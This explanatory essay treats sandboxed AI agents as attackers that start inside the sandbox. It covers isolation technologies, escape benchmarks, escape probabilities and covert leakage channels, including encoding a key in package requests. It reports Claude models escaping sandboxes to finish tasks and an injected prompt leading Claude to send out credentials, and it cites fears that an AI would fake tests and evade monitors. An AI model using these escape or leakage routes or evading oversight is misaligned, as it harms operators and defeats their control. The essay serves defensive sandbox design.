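# AI agents as attackers that start inside the sandbox

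## What is a sandbox, and what does it mean for an attacker to start inside one?

A sandbox is an environment meant to limit what the code running inside it can reach. Cloud providers put each customer's programs in one so that no customer can read another's data. More recently, sandboxes have become the usual place to run AI agents. An agent here is a language model that uses tools in a loop, including at least one tool that executes code.

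An outside intruder must first get some code running on the target, for example through a flaw in a web server or with a stolen password. Security engineers call this first success a foothold, or initial access, and a sandbox around that code matters only afterward. A coding agent doesn't need to gain a foothold, because its operator gives it a shell (the program that takes typed commands and runs them) at the start of the job. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, which presents a benchmark of how well models break out of containers, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) write that code execution in such deployments is "granted by design rather than obtained through exploitation", and that initial access is no barrier. They work at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models.

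Call the machine that runs the sandbox the host. An outsider's chance of reaching it is roughly a product:

P(reach the host) = P(foothold) × P(escape, given a foothold)

An isolation boundary is any point where a mechanism is meant to stop code on one side from affecting the other. An escape is a crossing of that boundary against its rules. An agent with a shell can already run code inside the sandbox, so all the protection has to come from preventing an escape.

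### What stands between the code and the host

The kernel is the core of an operating system and has full control over memory, disks, network and devices. To open a file or send data, an ordinary program must make a system call, a request that the kernel either carries out or refuses. Any program can make system calls, including a hostile one, and the kernel code that handles them has bugs. gVisor's *Security Model*, a design document for a sandbox from Google, uses the term "attack surface" for all the interactions a malicious program can have with the rest of the system. It ranks bugs in the code that handles system calls as the most common kind that attackers exploit.

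A **container** is a group of processes with a separate view of the system. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017), a bulletin from the US standards agency, says that each application "can only see and affect itself". On Linux, namespaces give the container its own list of processes, users and network interfaces. Control groups cap its memory and processor time, and a filter called seccomp blocks chosen system calls. But the container shares the host's kernel, so an attacker inside can send requests straight to that kernel through every system call the filter leaves open and through the virtual filesystems that expose the kernel's state. One exploitable bug in the code that handles these requests can be enough to let the attacker escape the container.

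Tightening the filter helps up to a point. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) reports that a trivial Linux program needs 15 system calls, while a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224, plus 52 variants of a catch-all call for controlling devices. A coding agent that installs packages and compiles software presumably needs a number much closer to 224, so its operator cannot block many calls without breaking the agent's work.

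A **virtual machine** (VM) is a simulated computer with its own kernel. The hypervisor is the software that creates VMs and keeps them apart, and the guest is the system running inside a VM. Code in the guest makes its system calls to the guest kernel. To reach the host, an attacker who has completely taken over that kernel must still get past the processor's virtualisation features and the hypervisor, including the parts of it that imitate a disk or a network card. Agache and colleagues treat the guest kernel as untrusted from the start, so a VM can offer every kernel feature without weakening the boundary.

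That boundary is still software. QEMU, a widely used program for imitating a computer's hardware, has more than 1.4 million lines of code by Agache and colleagues' count, and the part of the Linux kernel it works with adds another 120,000. A **microVM** is a virtual machine with few devices, which exposes less of this code to the guest. Firecracker, the microVM software that Amazon built for its cloud services, has about 50,000 lines. It has no BIOS and no USB, sound or video devices, but keeps a network card, a disk, a serial console and what Amazon describes as a one-button keyboard for resetting the machine. Firecracker still relies on the host's Linux kernel for scheduling, memory management and disk access, and its designers accept that this means trusting more code.

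Another kind of sandbox uses a **user-space kernel** such as gVisor, a program that acts as the container's kernel while running on the host as an ordinary, tightly restricted process. When code in the sandbox requests its own process number, gVisor returns it from its own table without passing the request to the host kernel. Some requests do lead to host calls, such as when two processes have to wait for each other, but gVisor makes those calls itself and is limited to a short list of them. An attacker inside the sandbox can interact with gVisor directly but can reach the host kernel only through it. gVisor's developers argue in their introduction to its security that a breakout would take two exploits at once, one against gVisor and one against the host kernel, because the two share no code. They also say that gVisor does not stop attacks that leak data through the processor's timing and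 caches, or misuse of anything the operator has connected to the sandbox.

Most authorities consider plain containers weaker sandboxes than VMs. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues security weaknesses and defences, explains that kernels typically expose more attack surface than hypervisors. Marchand and colleagues report that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre treats hypervisor isolation as a bare minimum, with a container inside it for further restriction. The ranking of gVisor against VMs is less settled. gVisor's developers point out that code for emulating devices can be more complicated than a simple system call, and that virtualisation hardware does not by itself make a system safe. They have an interest in promoting their own product, but Firecracker's designers evidently had a similar worry, since they removed most of the device-emulation code.

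UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* sorts isolation along three axes: which tools the model has, whether its code can access the host, and what it can contact over the network. The technologies above mainly restrict access to the host. Limits on which outside destinations a sandbox may contact, called egress controls, must be configured separately. Even a perfect hypervisor does not stop an agent from using or leaking a password that the operator left in the guest if the guest has an open internet connection.

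### The path of one command

A language model receives and produces text. It cannot run anything itself, so another program has to act on its output. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the user's computer.

1. The Codex program assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, in this case to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The prompt also describes the sandbox: which folders the model may write to, and whether it has network access.
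2. Codex sends the prompt to a server that runs the model. The model returns a structured piece of text that names the shell tool and gives a command, here one that prints the README.
3. Codex starts the command as a process on the user's computer, under the sandbox's restrictions. From this point the kernel handles it like any other process.
4. Codex captures what the command printed, appends it to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call in it.

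OpenAI's hosted version follows the same steps in the same order, but on other machines. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) describes how OpenAI's API service forwards the model's proposed commands to a container and streams the output back while the command is still running. The model can propose several commands at once, and the service runs them in parallel sessions.

The model's weights, the agent loop that passes text back and forth, and the commands therefore each have their own location. When people say that an agent is "inside" a sandbox, they usually mean only that its commands run there. The weights are normally on the model provider's servers and don't affect whether the agent counts as inside. The loop's location varies among the systems documented by OpenAI, UK AISI and Anthropic.

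| System | Where the agent loop runs | Where its commands run |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | the user's computer | the same computer, under restrictions on the shell tool |
| OpenAI's hosted shell tool | OpenAI's API service | a hosted container |
| Inspect, UK AISI's testing framework | the main evaluation process | a separate container or VM |
| Claude Code | the user's computer, outside the sandbox | the same computer, in a sandbox that the operating system enforces |
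| Claude Cowork, first version | a VM on the user's computer | the same VM |
| Claude Cowork, later version | the user's computer, outside the VM | the VM |
| Claude Managed Agents, first version | a container | the same container |
| Claude Managed Agents, later version | outside the container | a container that the loop starts when needed |

Where the loop runs matters because the loop tends to hold things worth stealing. In the first version of Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running long jobs, the code that Claude wrote ran in the same container as the credentials. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that an attacker who could slip instructions to the model only had to get it to read its own environment. The attacker could then use the stolen tokens to open new, unrestricted sessions, without having to escape the container. Anthropic moved the loop out of the container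 and put the credentials where the sandbox cannot reach them. Xu and colleagues describe a similar arrangement at OpenAI, where the container holds only placeholders and a proxy outside it inserts the real secrets into requests to approved destinations.

A loop that runs outside the sandbox is still exposed to it, because the loop reads everything the commands print. UK AISI says a sandboxed agent might use injection attacks to reach Inspect's own code, and that it is working on defences. The sandbox may also cover the agent's shell but none of its other tools. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, so tools a user adds through MCP, a common standard for connecting models to other software, have to enforce their own limits.

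### Three routes to a hostile agent

Why would an agent attack its sandbox at all? Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives three sources of risk.

An outside attacker may target the software around the model, or the model itself through prompt injection, which hides instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page or a project's README file, to make it serve the attacker. The user may also direct the agent to do harm, either out of malice or by carelessly ordering a destructive command without understanding it. Finally, the model may take a harmful action that nobody asked for. Anthropic reports that Claude models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to finish a task. It adds that more capable models make fewer plain mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

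Some cases don't fit under a single heading. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher sent an employee a friendly email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt included routine setup steps and an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. The researcher was playing an outside attacker, but Claude received the instruction from the legitimate user and did what that user appeared to want.

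These distinctions don't matter at the sandbox boundary. A kernel bug is just as exploitable no matter who wants to exploit it, and a credential that never enters the sandbox cannot leak from it by any of the three routes. Engineers can therefore assume the agent is hostile when they design a sandbox, without taking a view on whether it is. Firecracker's designers similarly treat every guest as untrusted, though most of Amazon's customers presumably mean no harm.

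This effort is not wasted even if the model is well behaved, because trusting its motives rules out only one of the three routes. Intent does affect risk, as Marchand and colleagues acknowledge, and an operator choosing between a VM and a container will want to know how likely an attack is. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark of resistance to prompt injection, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts and in 5–6% of cases after 100 attempts that adapted to its responses. Those rates are low for any one user, but high enough that a company running agents on untrusted web pages all day needs to plan for one eventually being hijacked.

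The routes do differ when a person can lift the restrictions. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, and Anthropic warns that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can get a command run outside the sandbox. A malicious user could approve the exception deliberately. Assuming that the agent is hostile doesn't determine who can lift the restrictions, so the operator has to decide that separately.

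Marchand and colleagues set out the resulting threat model most explicitly. The attacker has an interactive shell in a Linux container, usually with full administrator rights there, and a network connection to both the host and the internet. It knows that it is in a container and that it should get out, but not which weakness is present. Nobody is watching, and its only time limit is a budget of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. It succeeds if it reads a file on the host that should be inaccessible from inside the container. The threat model excludes attacks on the hypervisor, leaks through the processor's hardware and attempts to persuade a human to help.

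Those exclusions keep a benchmark measurable, but an operator cannot rely on an attacker to respect them. A real attacker also doesn't have to reach the host to do damage if the files it wants are already in the sandbox and the network rules allow it to send them out.

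## Which steps of an intrusion does the agent skip, and which remain?

Gaining a foothold is only one stage of an intrusion. Security teams often describe the others using ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' methods. ATT&CK groups the methods by tactic, meaning the attacker's immediate goal, and lists 15 tactics for company networks. The table covers eight of them, in MITRE's order, and compares an outsider with an agent that has a shell in a sandbox.

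| Tactic | What an outsider must do | What the agent already has | What the agent still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Learn which machines, software and staff the target has | A prompt that describes its surroundings, and commands for inspecting them | Find a weakness in the sandbox |
| Initial access | Exploit a flaw, steal a password or deceive an employee | A shell from the operator | Nothing |
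| Execution | Get the target to run hostile code | Permission to run almost any command in the sandbox | Run code on the host |
| Persistence | Keep access through reboots and password changes | Access until the job ends | Set up anything that has to outlast the job |
| Privilege escalation | Get from an ordinary account to administrator rights | Often, administrator rights inside the container | Gain rights on the host |
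| Lateral movement | Get from the first machine to others | The network routes and credentials that came with the job | Reach everything else |
| Command and control | Build a hidden channel for sending orders | The agent loop, which the operator runs | Nothing while the loop runs |
| Exfiltration | Get stolen data out unnoticed | Any outside connection that came with the job | Get data past the egress controls |

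The agent skips initial access, and it skips command and control for as long as the loop runs. It has a head start on the other steps, large or small depending on what the operator has put in the sandbox.

### What a foothold costs an outsider

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, spent more than 500,000 hours investigating intrusions in 2025. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that 32% of these intrusions began with an exploited software flaw and 11% with voice phishing, in which the attacker calls someone, often at an IT help desk, and talks them into granting access. Verizon's annual breach report puts the share for exploited flaws at 31%, up from 20% a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. The attacker's foothold may not last, because a changed password can limit its use, according to MITRE's *Initial Access*.

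Footholds are valuable enough that some criminal groups specialise in gaining them. According to Kutscher, 10% of all intrusions and 30% of ransomware operations began with access that an earlier attacker had gained. In 2022 the first group typically took more than eight hours to hand its access to the second. By 2025 the median was 22 seconds, because the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools while breaking in. The second group then starts in much the same position as a hostile agent, with access and tools already in place.

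An agent can start with a better foothold than an outsider would gain. Someone who exploits a flaw in a web server normally gets only the rights of that server program, and may find few useful tools on the machine. The agents that Marchand and colleagues tested had the standard command-line tools and usually had administrator rights. A coding agent will often have a compiler too, because it needs one for its work.

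### The work that remains

The main remaining step is privilege escalation, because getting from the container to the host means gaining rights that the operator did not grant. The agent must first find a flaw to exploit. To test how much this search adds to the difficulty, Marchand and colleagues gave two models a hint naming the flaw. The hint helped both models early in their runs. When the models could use more tokens, it still roughly doubled Claude Opus 4.5's success rate on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5's. Finding the flaw is therefore a real part of the work for some models, even when they start inside the sandbox.

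Command and control is easier for the agent than it appears from the table. Attackers commonly disguise this traffic as normal, expected traffic, according to *Credential Access (TA0006)*, a reference page from CISA, the US cyber defence agency. An agent doesn't need to, because messages between the loop and the model are already expected. But the operator can read those messages and cut them off.

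Evidence on how people misuse AI mostly covers the early stages of an intrusion. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) uses ATT&CK to classify the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. Of the account holders, 69% had used models to develop attack tools such as malware, while 6.5% had used them for lateral movement. Container escape was also relatively rare. These figures are weak evidence of how well a model would handle the stages that remain for an agent in a sandbox, because the account holders were attacking from outside and the paper included only accounts with enough detail to classify.

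Counting stages is a poor measure of danger. The highest-risk attacker in the data ran an espionage campaign in which Claude Code carried out many of the steps. That attacker used 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk actors used at least as many. Guru and colleagues attribute the higher risk to the attacker having an agent chain the steps together, which ATT&CK had no category for. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) describe an October release that adds techniques focused on AI or enabled by it.

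### What the agent lacks

An outside attacker works from machines that the target doesn't control, and can use them to prepare tools, hide its identity and store stolen data. An agent has only its sandbox, unless the network rules let it reach something else.

The agent also has no anonymity. The operator knows which job it is doing, and the loop records its commands and their output. Outside attackers can stay hidden for a long time. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, the median intrusion went undetected for 14 days, and the median espionage intrusion for 122. One backdoor on network equipment went unnoticed for nearly 400 days, much longer than the 90 days that companies typically keep their logs. An agent's transcript would make an investigator's job much easier, but it helps stop an attack only if a person or a program reads it in time. It also doesn't record everything that a program does after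 the agent starts it in the background.

The operator decides when the agent runs and on which machine, so the agent can use only the flaws that its own sandbox has during the job. An outsider can probe thousands of companies and attack the weakest, or wait for a new flaw to appear. Waiting can help the outsider, since Kutscher estimates that exploitation now begins, on average, seven days before a patch is available.

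Finally, the agent depends on calls to the model, so it cannot choose another command if the operator stops those calls. Programs it has already started can keep running until the operator shuts down the sandbox, and shutting down the sandbox won't stop any that are running on the host.

These handicaps make the agent a weaker attacker than an outsider in some respects. It is easier to identify and stop, and a difficult exploit may take longer than the job allows. But most of what the agent lacks would help it get in or stay in, and it is already in. Being able to stop the agent helps most when the operator reacts quickly, since an operator who reviews the logs once a day will not interrupt an escape that takes an hour.

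The agent's handicaps matter least when an outsider hijacks it through prompt injection. The outsider still has machines, anonymity and a choice of victims, and also gains the agent's position inside the sandbox. The injection has to work first, so it is a form of initial access.

### The arithmetic of a free foothold

As an invented example, suppose an attempt to gain a foothold succeeds with probability f = 5%, and the sandbox boundary then fails with probability b = 2%.

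Outsider: f × b = 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1%

Agent: b = 2%

The agent is 20 times as likely as an outsider to reach the host. That factor is 1/f, where f is the outsider's chance of getting into the sandbox, so it doesn't depend on the quality of the sandbox. A stronger sandbox lowers both attackers' chances by the same proportion, whereas better passwords or a better firewall lower only the outsider's.

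With f at 5%, the agent's handicaps would make it less likely to succeed than the outsider only if they cut its chance of escaping to less than a twentieth of the outsider's. If a short job and close logging cut the agent's chance of escaping by four-fifths, from 2% to 0.4%, it would still be four times as likely to succeed as the outsider.

This calculation simplifies by using the same b for both attackers. Outsiders who get in are probably more skilled than average, so their b could be higher than the agent's. But an agent with administrator rights and a full set of tools may have the higher b.

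The 2% chance of escape also applies only if the agent attacks, which most agents presumably never do. If agents turned hostile in one job in 1,000, the chance of escape per job would be 0.002%. An operator needs that lower figure to estimate how many incidents to expect. But b is the number to use for judging whether the sandbox is strong enough, because the sandbox doesn't affect how often agents turn hostile.

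A common security formula calculates risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and impact. Guru and colleagues point out that the result is zero if any one factor is zero, so they add the parts of their own score instead. If no outsider can reach a sandboxed machine, f is zero and so is the outsider's chance, however weak the sandbox is. Once the operator runs an agent there, the chance becomes b, which there may have been no reason to measure before.

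### Counting the wrong attempts

Records of past attacks can make b look much smaller than it is. Suppose a company has logged 10,000 attack campaigns, of which 100 gained a foothold and none escaped the sandbox. The other 9,900 never reached the sandbox, so the record shows no failures in 100 tests rather than in 10,000.

A clean record can't show that b is zero, but it can rule out large values. If the boundary fails with chance b in each independent test, the chance that it holds in all n tests is (1 − b)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of b at which a record this clean would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

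(1 − b)^n = 0.05

b = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

With n = 100, the bound is about 3%. With n = 10,000 it would be about 0.03%, which is 100 times too low.

The 0.03% is a correct bound on f × b, the chance that a whole campaign reaches the host. In these records f is 1%, so dividing 0.03% by 1% again gives a bound of 3% on b. It is a mistake to apply the 0.03% to an attacker that starts inside. Over 1,000 hostile agent runs, a b of 0.03% would mean 0.3 escapes on average, and a b of 3% would mean 30. If no campaign had gained a foothold, the sandbox would not have been tested, and the records would be compatible with any value of b.

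Published breach statistics don't measure how often an attempted exploit works. Mandiant's 32% is the share of successful intrusions that began with an exploited flaw, so it leaves out failed attempts. The rarity of container escape among the banned accounts is also no evidence that containers prevent escape, because many of those users may never have encountered a container.

An operator can make the same mistake with its own agents. Suppose 10,000 agent jobs ran without an escape, but only 20 agents tried to get out. The relevant n is 20, and the upper bound on b is about 14%. If nobody knows how many tried, the record gives no usable bound.

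Benchmarks avoid part of this problem by telling every agent to escape. But Marchand and colleagues planted a flaw in each container, so their success rates measure how often a model exploits a flaw when one is present. To get b for a real sandbox, an operator would also need to know how likely the sandbox is to contain such a flaw.

### What changes over many runs

The figures so far are for one attempt per attacker, but an agent can make many more. Marchand and colleagues found that many of their runs cost about $1, so 1,000 attempts could cost about $1,000.

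If each run independently has a chance p of escaping, the chance of at least one escape in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At p = 0.1%, that is about 63% after 1,000 runs. The same formula applies to an outsider who tries 1,000 similar companies once each, with a 0.1% chance of success per company. The outsider will probably reach a host somewhere, but the risk to each company is still 0.1%.

Runs against a single sandbox often aren't independent, because they all face the same software and settings. Suppose instead that the sandbox has a 10% chance of containing a hole the agent could find, and that each run has a 1% chance of finding the hole if it exists. The first run again has a 0.1% chance of escaping, but the chance that at least one run escapes now levels off at 10% as the number of runs grows.

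| Number of runs | Chance of at least one escape if every run is independent | Chance of at least one escape if all runs share the same possible hole |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 10% |

The two models are almost indistinguishable after ten runs but differ by a factor of six after 1,000, so an operator planning for heavy use has to consider what kind of flaw is likely.

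The shared-hole model suits flaws that are present in every run or in none, such as a management interface left open to the container, a default password on the host, or an unpatched kernel bug. If the flaw is absent, making more attempts does not help the agent.

Treating each attempt as an independent chance fits attacks in which luck affects every attempt. One example is exploiting a race condition, a bug that an attacker can use only when two operations overlap in just the right way. Another is getting a dangerous command past a human reviewer who approves one in a thousand through inattention. But the race condition has to exist in the kernel for any attempt to work, so however many times the attacker tries, the chance of success can't exceed the chance that the bug is there.

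Prompt injection may fall between the two. Anthropic reported that single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 0.1% of the time. At that rate, 100 independent attempts would have a 9.5% chance of at least one success, but Anthropic's adaptive attackers reached only 5–6%. Perhaps some test cases were much harder to attack than others, which would make the success rate rise more slowly with repeated attempts. Rounding could also explain the gap, because a true rate of 0.06% would round to 0.1% and give nearly 6% after 100 independent attempts.

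The 10% ceiling holds only while the sandbox and the attacker stay the same. A software update can introduce a new hole. If each of four updates in a year had an independent 10% chance of introducing a hole the agent could find, the chance of at least one that year would be about 34%. A more capable model can also find holes that earlier models missed. Marchand and colleagues note that success on a single flaw need not rise smoothly with the number of tokens used, so a flaw may still be exploitable in longer runs even if runs of a given length produce no escapes.

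The agents in that benchmark started each attempt with no memory of earlier ones, and Marchand and colleagues expect that persistent memory might improve the agents' results. An attacker that keeps notes on what failed could do better on later attempts, and neither column of the table accounts for this.

Detection helps the operator. Marchand and colleagues count a crashed sandbox as a failure because in a real deployment it would attract attention and leave the agent unable to act. Suppose each run has a 0.1% chance of escaping and a 1% chance of setting off an alarm that ends the whole series. The chance that an escape comes before the alarm is 0.1 / (0.1 + 1), or about 9%, however many runs the attacker planned. This protection requires the operator to halt every run at the first alarm. If the operator restarts the crashed sandbox and lets the other runs continue, the chance of an escape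 rises towards 63% again over 1,000 runs.

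## Which security models already assume hostile code inside?

Cloud providers, browser developers and operating-system researchers planned for hostile code inside their systems long before language models had shell access. A security engineer could fairly argue that a sandboxed agent is not a new problem. How far this is true depends on whom each older system was designed to protect, and from what.

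| Model | What the attacker starts with | What the designers aim to guarantee | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confinement problem | A program that the victim runs on private data, plus an accomplice on the same machine | The program cannot pass the data to the accomplice | Whether the program does its job properly |
| Cloud microVM | Any Linux program, and control of the guest kernel | No access to the host or to other customers' data | Leaks through power use and temperature |
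| gVisor sandbox | Any program in a container, usually with network access | No hostile code runs on the host | Leaks through the processor, and weak services that the program can reach |
| Browser site isolation | Control of the process that draws one site's pages | Most private data from other sites stays out of that process | Attacks on the operating system's kernel |
| Zero trust | A presence on the organisation's network | Being on the network earns no access by itself | Misuse of access that the rules allow |

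### Running someone else's program on private data

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs another person's program on confidential data. The program might be a tax calculator. It has to read the customer's figures to do its work, so rules about who may read them can't stop it from passing them to its owner. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem, and he required a solution to make any confined program unable to leak. He accepted that some programs would stop working as a result. He also pointed out that a leak is harder to notice than a miscalculation, which produces wrong answers, because a leak usually leaves no sign.

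Lampson sorted the ways out into three groups:

- **Storage channels** are places where the program can write and its owner can later read, such as a temporary file. A file lock counts too, because one program can signal to another by holding a file open or closing it.
- **Legitimate channels** are outputs that the program is supposed to produce. Lampson's example is the bill, whose amount can encode a few bits of the customer's data, or a few tens of bits.
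- **Covert channels** were never meant to carry information. The program can vary how hard it works the disk, and its owner can read the message from how quickly the machine responds to other programs.

A covert channel is usually noisy, but noise only slows it down. Lampson noted that information theory allows a message to get through reliably however small the program's effect on the machine, provided the effect isn't zero. Suppose, as an invented case, that the program sends one signal a second and its owner misreads 40% of them. If p is the chance of misreading a signal, the most information each signal can carry is

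C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

At p = 0.4, that comes to about 0.029 bits per signal. Sending a 256-bit encryption key would take about 8,800 signals, or two and a half hours, and sending a gigabyte of customer records would take almost 9,000 years.

That difference matters for Lampson's easier remedy, which is to accept some leakage and limit its rate. A low limit protects a large dataset very well but barely protects a password.

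Lampson's stricter remedies are harder to apply. A program that calls no other program cannot leak, but he called this rule "quite impractical", since even routine requests to the operating system would break it. He instead proposed masking, in which the customer decides in advance everything the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. The customer calculates the bill from published prices, and the program's owner can only accept or refuse the job. For covert channels, the operating system would have to hold the program to a fixed pace or generate pointless disk activity to hide the real pattern. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that storage and legitimate channels could be closed with little overhead, but that closing covert channels seemed to reduce performance unreasonably.

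### Clouds that rent to anyone

A malicious customer of a public cloud can run code on its servers just by opening an account. Amazon built Firecracker for Lambda, a service that runs short programs for hundreds of thousands of customers, with hundreds or thousands of microVMs on each server. Agache and colleagues wanted to stop a customer's program from gaining rights on the host, reading other customers' data or signalling to other programs through covert channels. They found that no single layer could block every leak through the processor, so they combined measures. For example, Amazon turns off the feature that lets two programs share a processor core and avoids sharing files and memory pages between microVMs.

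The designers also planned for a bug in Firecracker itself. A wrapper called the jailer gives each Firecracker process a nearly empty filesystem and limits it to 24 system calls and 30 device-control calls. An attacker who breaks out of the guest and into Firecracker is therefore still inside another sandbox.

*Containing a Real Vulnerability* (2020) also assumes that an attacker will compromise the user-space kernel of gVisor, Google's sandbox. The attacker then needs a second exploit to reach the host, and the host is safest if that exploit has to be of a different kind from the first. If two layers each have a 10% chance of failing, an attacker gets through both 1% of the time when the failures are independent, but 10% of the time when one bug opens both.

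These systems put their strongest boundary between different owners' code. Before Firecracker, Lambda used VMs to separate customers but only containers to separate the programs of a single customer. gVisor draws its boundary around a pod, a group of containers that run together, so a flaw in its user-space kernel could let one container take over others in the pod. Lambda also reuses a microVM for up to 12 hours of calls to the same program, and data from one call can remain for the next. Lampson's rules forbid this, but Amazon can allow it because all the calls belong to one customer, whom it isn't trying to protect from their own code.

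None of these layers protects a weak service that the sandbox can reach over the network. gVisor's developers write that "a sandbox is not a substitute for a secure architecture."

### Browsers after a takeover

Browsers routinely download and run code from untrusted websites. By the late 2000s, they were drawing pages in restricted processes called renderers, so that a malicious page couldn't install software on the user's computer. But pages from several sites could share a renderer. An attacker could load a victim's bank site inside a hostile page, and only checks made by that renderer separated the two sites.

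*Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes how Google rebuilt Chrome on the assumption that those checks fail. The paper covers two kinds of attacker. The first fully controls the renderer, and can read all of its memory and send forged requests to the rest of the browser. The second can only read the renderer's memory, using flaws such as Spectre in how processors execute instructions before knowing whether they are needed. The second attacker is weaker but harder to eliminate, because the attack doesn't need a bug in the browser and no browser update can remove the cause.

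Chrome responded by giving each site its own renderer and keeping other sites' data out of it. A separate, more privileged process holds the cookies and saved passwords, and controls what each renderer can access without relying on any information the renderer provides about itself. The user's stored card numbers also stay out of the renderer until the user indicates that a site should get them. The change took almost 450,000 lines of code. It increased memory use by 9–13% and page-loading time by less than 2.25%. According to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*, it has been on by default for all sites since version 67 of desktop Chrome.

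Some data can still reach a compromised renderer. Web pages may embed images and scripts from anywhere, so Chrome can't withhold those, and two addresses within the same site can share a renderer. Reis and colleagues assume the operating system keeps processes separate and leave kernel attacks out of scope, but a container has to withstand those attacks.

### Container escapes and zero trust

Research on container escapes assumes by definition that the attacker's code is already running in the container, but it offers the defender no guarantee. *A Compendium of Container Escapes* (Edwards and Freeman, 2019), a talk at the Black Hat security conference, covered flaws in the software that runs containers, insecure configuration, and kernel exploits. Its examples of insecure configuration include sharing a host folder with the container and leaving a management interface where the container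 can reach it. Such settings can allow an escape without any bug. Seven years later, Marchand and colleagues planted weaknesses of much the same classes in their benchmark, which supports the view that agents are attacking long-known kinds of weakness.

Zero trust applies a similar assumption to a whole organisation. Companies used to put a firewall around the office network and trust most of what was inside. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*, a guide for people who design company security, starts from the opposite assumption, often called "assume breach". Its definition, as reproduced in ComplexDiscovery's *Content Assessment*, describes "a network viewed as compromised", where systems decide each request separately and grant only the access it needs. According to the guide's abstract, by Rose, a machine's location on the network no longer earns it much trust, and protection applies to each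 service or account.

The definition covers only minimising uncertainty in access decisions, and a correct decision can still let a hostile request through. An agent with permission to read a database passes the check even if someone has hijacked it, just as a dishonest employee with the same permission would.

### Where an agent differs from a cloud customer

The objection that existing security models already assume hostile code is right about the boundary between the sandbox and the host. A microVM that holds against malicious cloud customers should hold against an agent of similar skill, so agents don't require a new kind of hypervisor. Vendors seem to agree. gVisor's current web page, *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents*, offers agent operators the same layered design that Google built for ordinary programs.

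Cloud sandboxes and agent sandboxes have to protect different parties. A cloud customer brings its own data and passwords into the sandbox and has no reason to steal them, so the provider only has to protect the host and everyone else's data. The customer can normally use the internet freely. An agent works on its operator's source code and records, often with the operator's credentials, so the operator is the most likely victim of a leak, and Firecracker was not designed to prevent that kind of leak.

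The customer in Lampson's confinement problem is in nearly the same position as the agent's operator. Both give private data to a program they can't fully trust and want an answer back without a leak. But masking requires the customer to know in advance what will leave the sandbox. This is possible with a bill, whereas an operator seldom knows in advance which packages a coding agent will need to download or what it will need to look up.

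An agent can leak secrets through legitimate package requests. If it can choose from a million packages, each request can encode about 20 bits, since log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 20. Thirteen requests would be enough to leak a 256-bit key to an accomplice who could see which packages the agent requested. Rate limits are little use against a leak that small. An operator can close this channel completely by downloading a fixed set of packages before the agent starts, because the requests then go out before the agent has read anything, but the operator has to predict which packages the job will need.

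Site isolation is hard to apply to agents for a different reason. Chrome is safer because it keeps each site's data in a separate process, and people rarely need a web page to read their bank balance and their email together. Agents, however, are useful largely because they combine sources. An agent that answers a customer's complaint has to read both the complaint, which a stranger wrote, and the company's order records. Putting these in separate sandboxes would prevent theft of the records, but the agent could no longer answer the complaint.

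So the objection fails for data and credentials, though even there the confinement problem is 53 years old. More people now face it. Cloud providers could mostly avoid it by letting customers look after their own data, but anyone who gives an agent private files and a network connection has to deal with it.

### Containment for an AI that wants to get out

Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, applied these ideas to AI years before coding agents were in common use. They expected an artificial general intelligence, a system as capable as a person at most mental work, to fake its test results, interfere with monitoring and hide copies of itself in the computer's firmware. The attacker in their model therefore has code execution, a motive and possibly more skill than the people who built the sandbox. They saw containment only as a way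 to test a system safely while researchers look for something better.

The scheme has three levels, based on how much inconvenience researchers will accept. Light containment covers virtual machines, firewalls and software sandboxes. Medium containment adds moderately inconvenient measures, such as live outside supervision and preventing the system from accumulating information about its researchers across runs. Heavy containment is for an attacker who can exploit any weakness that exists even in theory, and might let the system answer only a few yes-or-no questions.

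Nearly all the sandboxing in current agent products would count as light containment by this standard. Babcock and colleagues doubted that light containment could hold a superintelligent system but thought it worthwhile against weaker ones. Heavy containment does not suit a coding agent. If the agent could give only yes-or-no answers, a hundred of them would carry at most 100 bits, enough for about 12 characters of code.

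Two of their arguments have held up well. They found that every major virtualisation and sandboxing product they checked had had a critical vulnerability in the previous two years, so they recommended stacking several dissimilar mechanisms. They would put alarms in the outer layers, where an attacker that has broken only the inner ones can't easily find or disable them. An attacker that fails then can't keep its progress and try again. They also argued that disconnecting the network is not enough, because the system can still tamper with its own tests, its monitors and the hardware.

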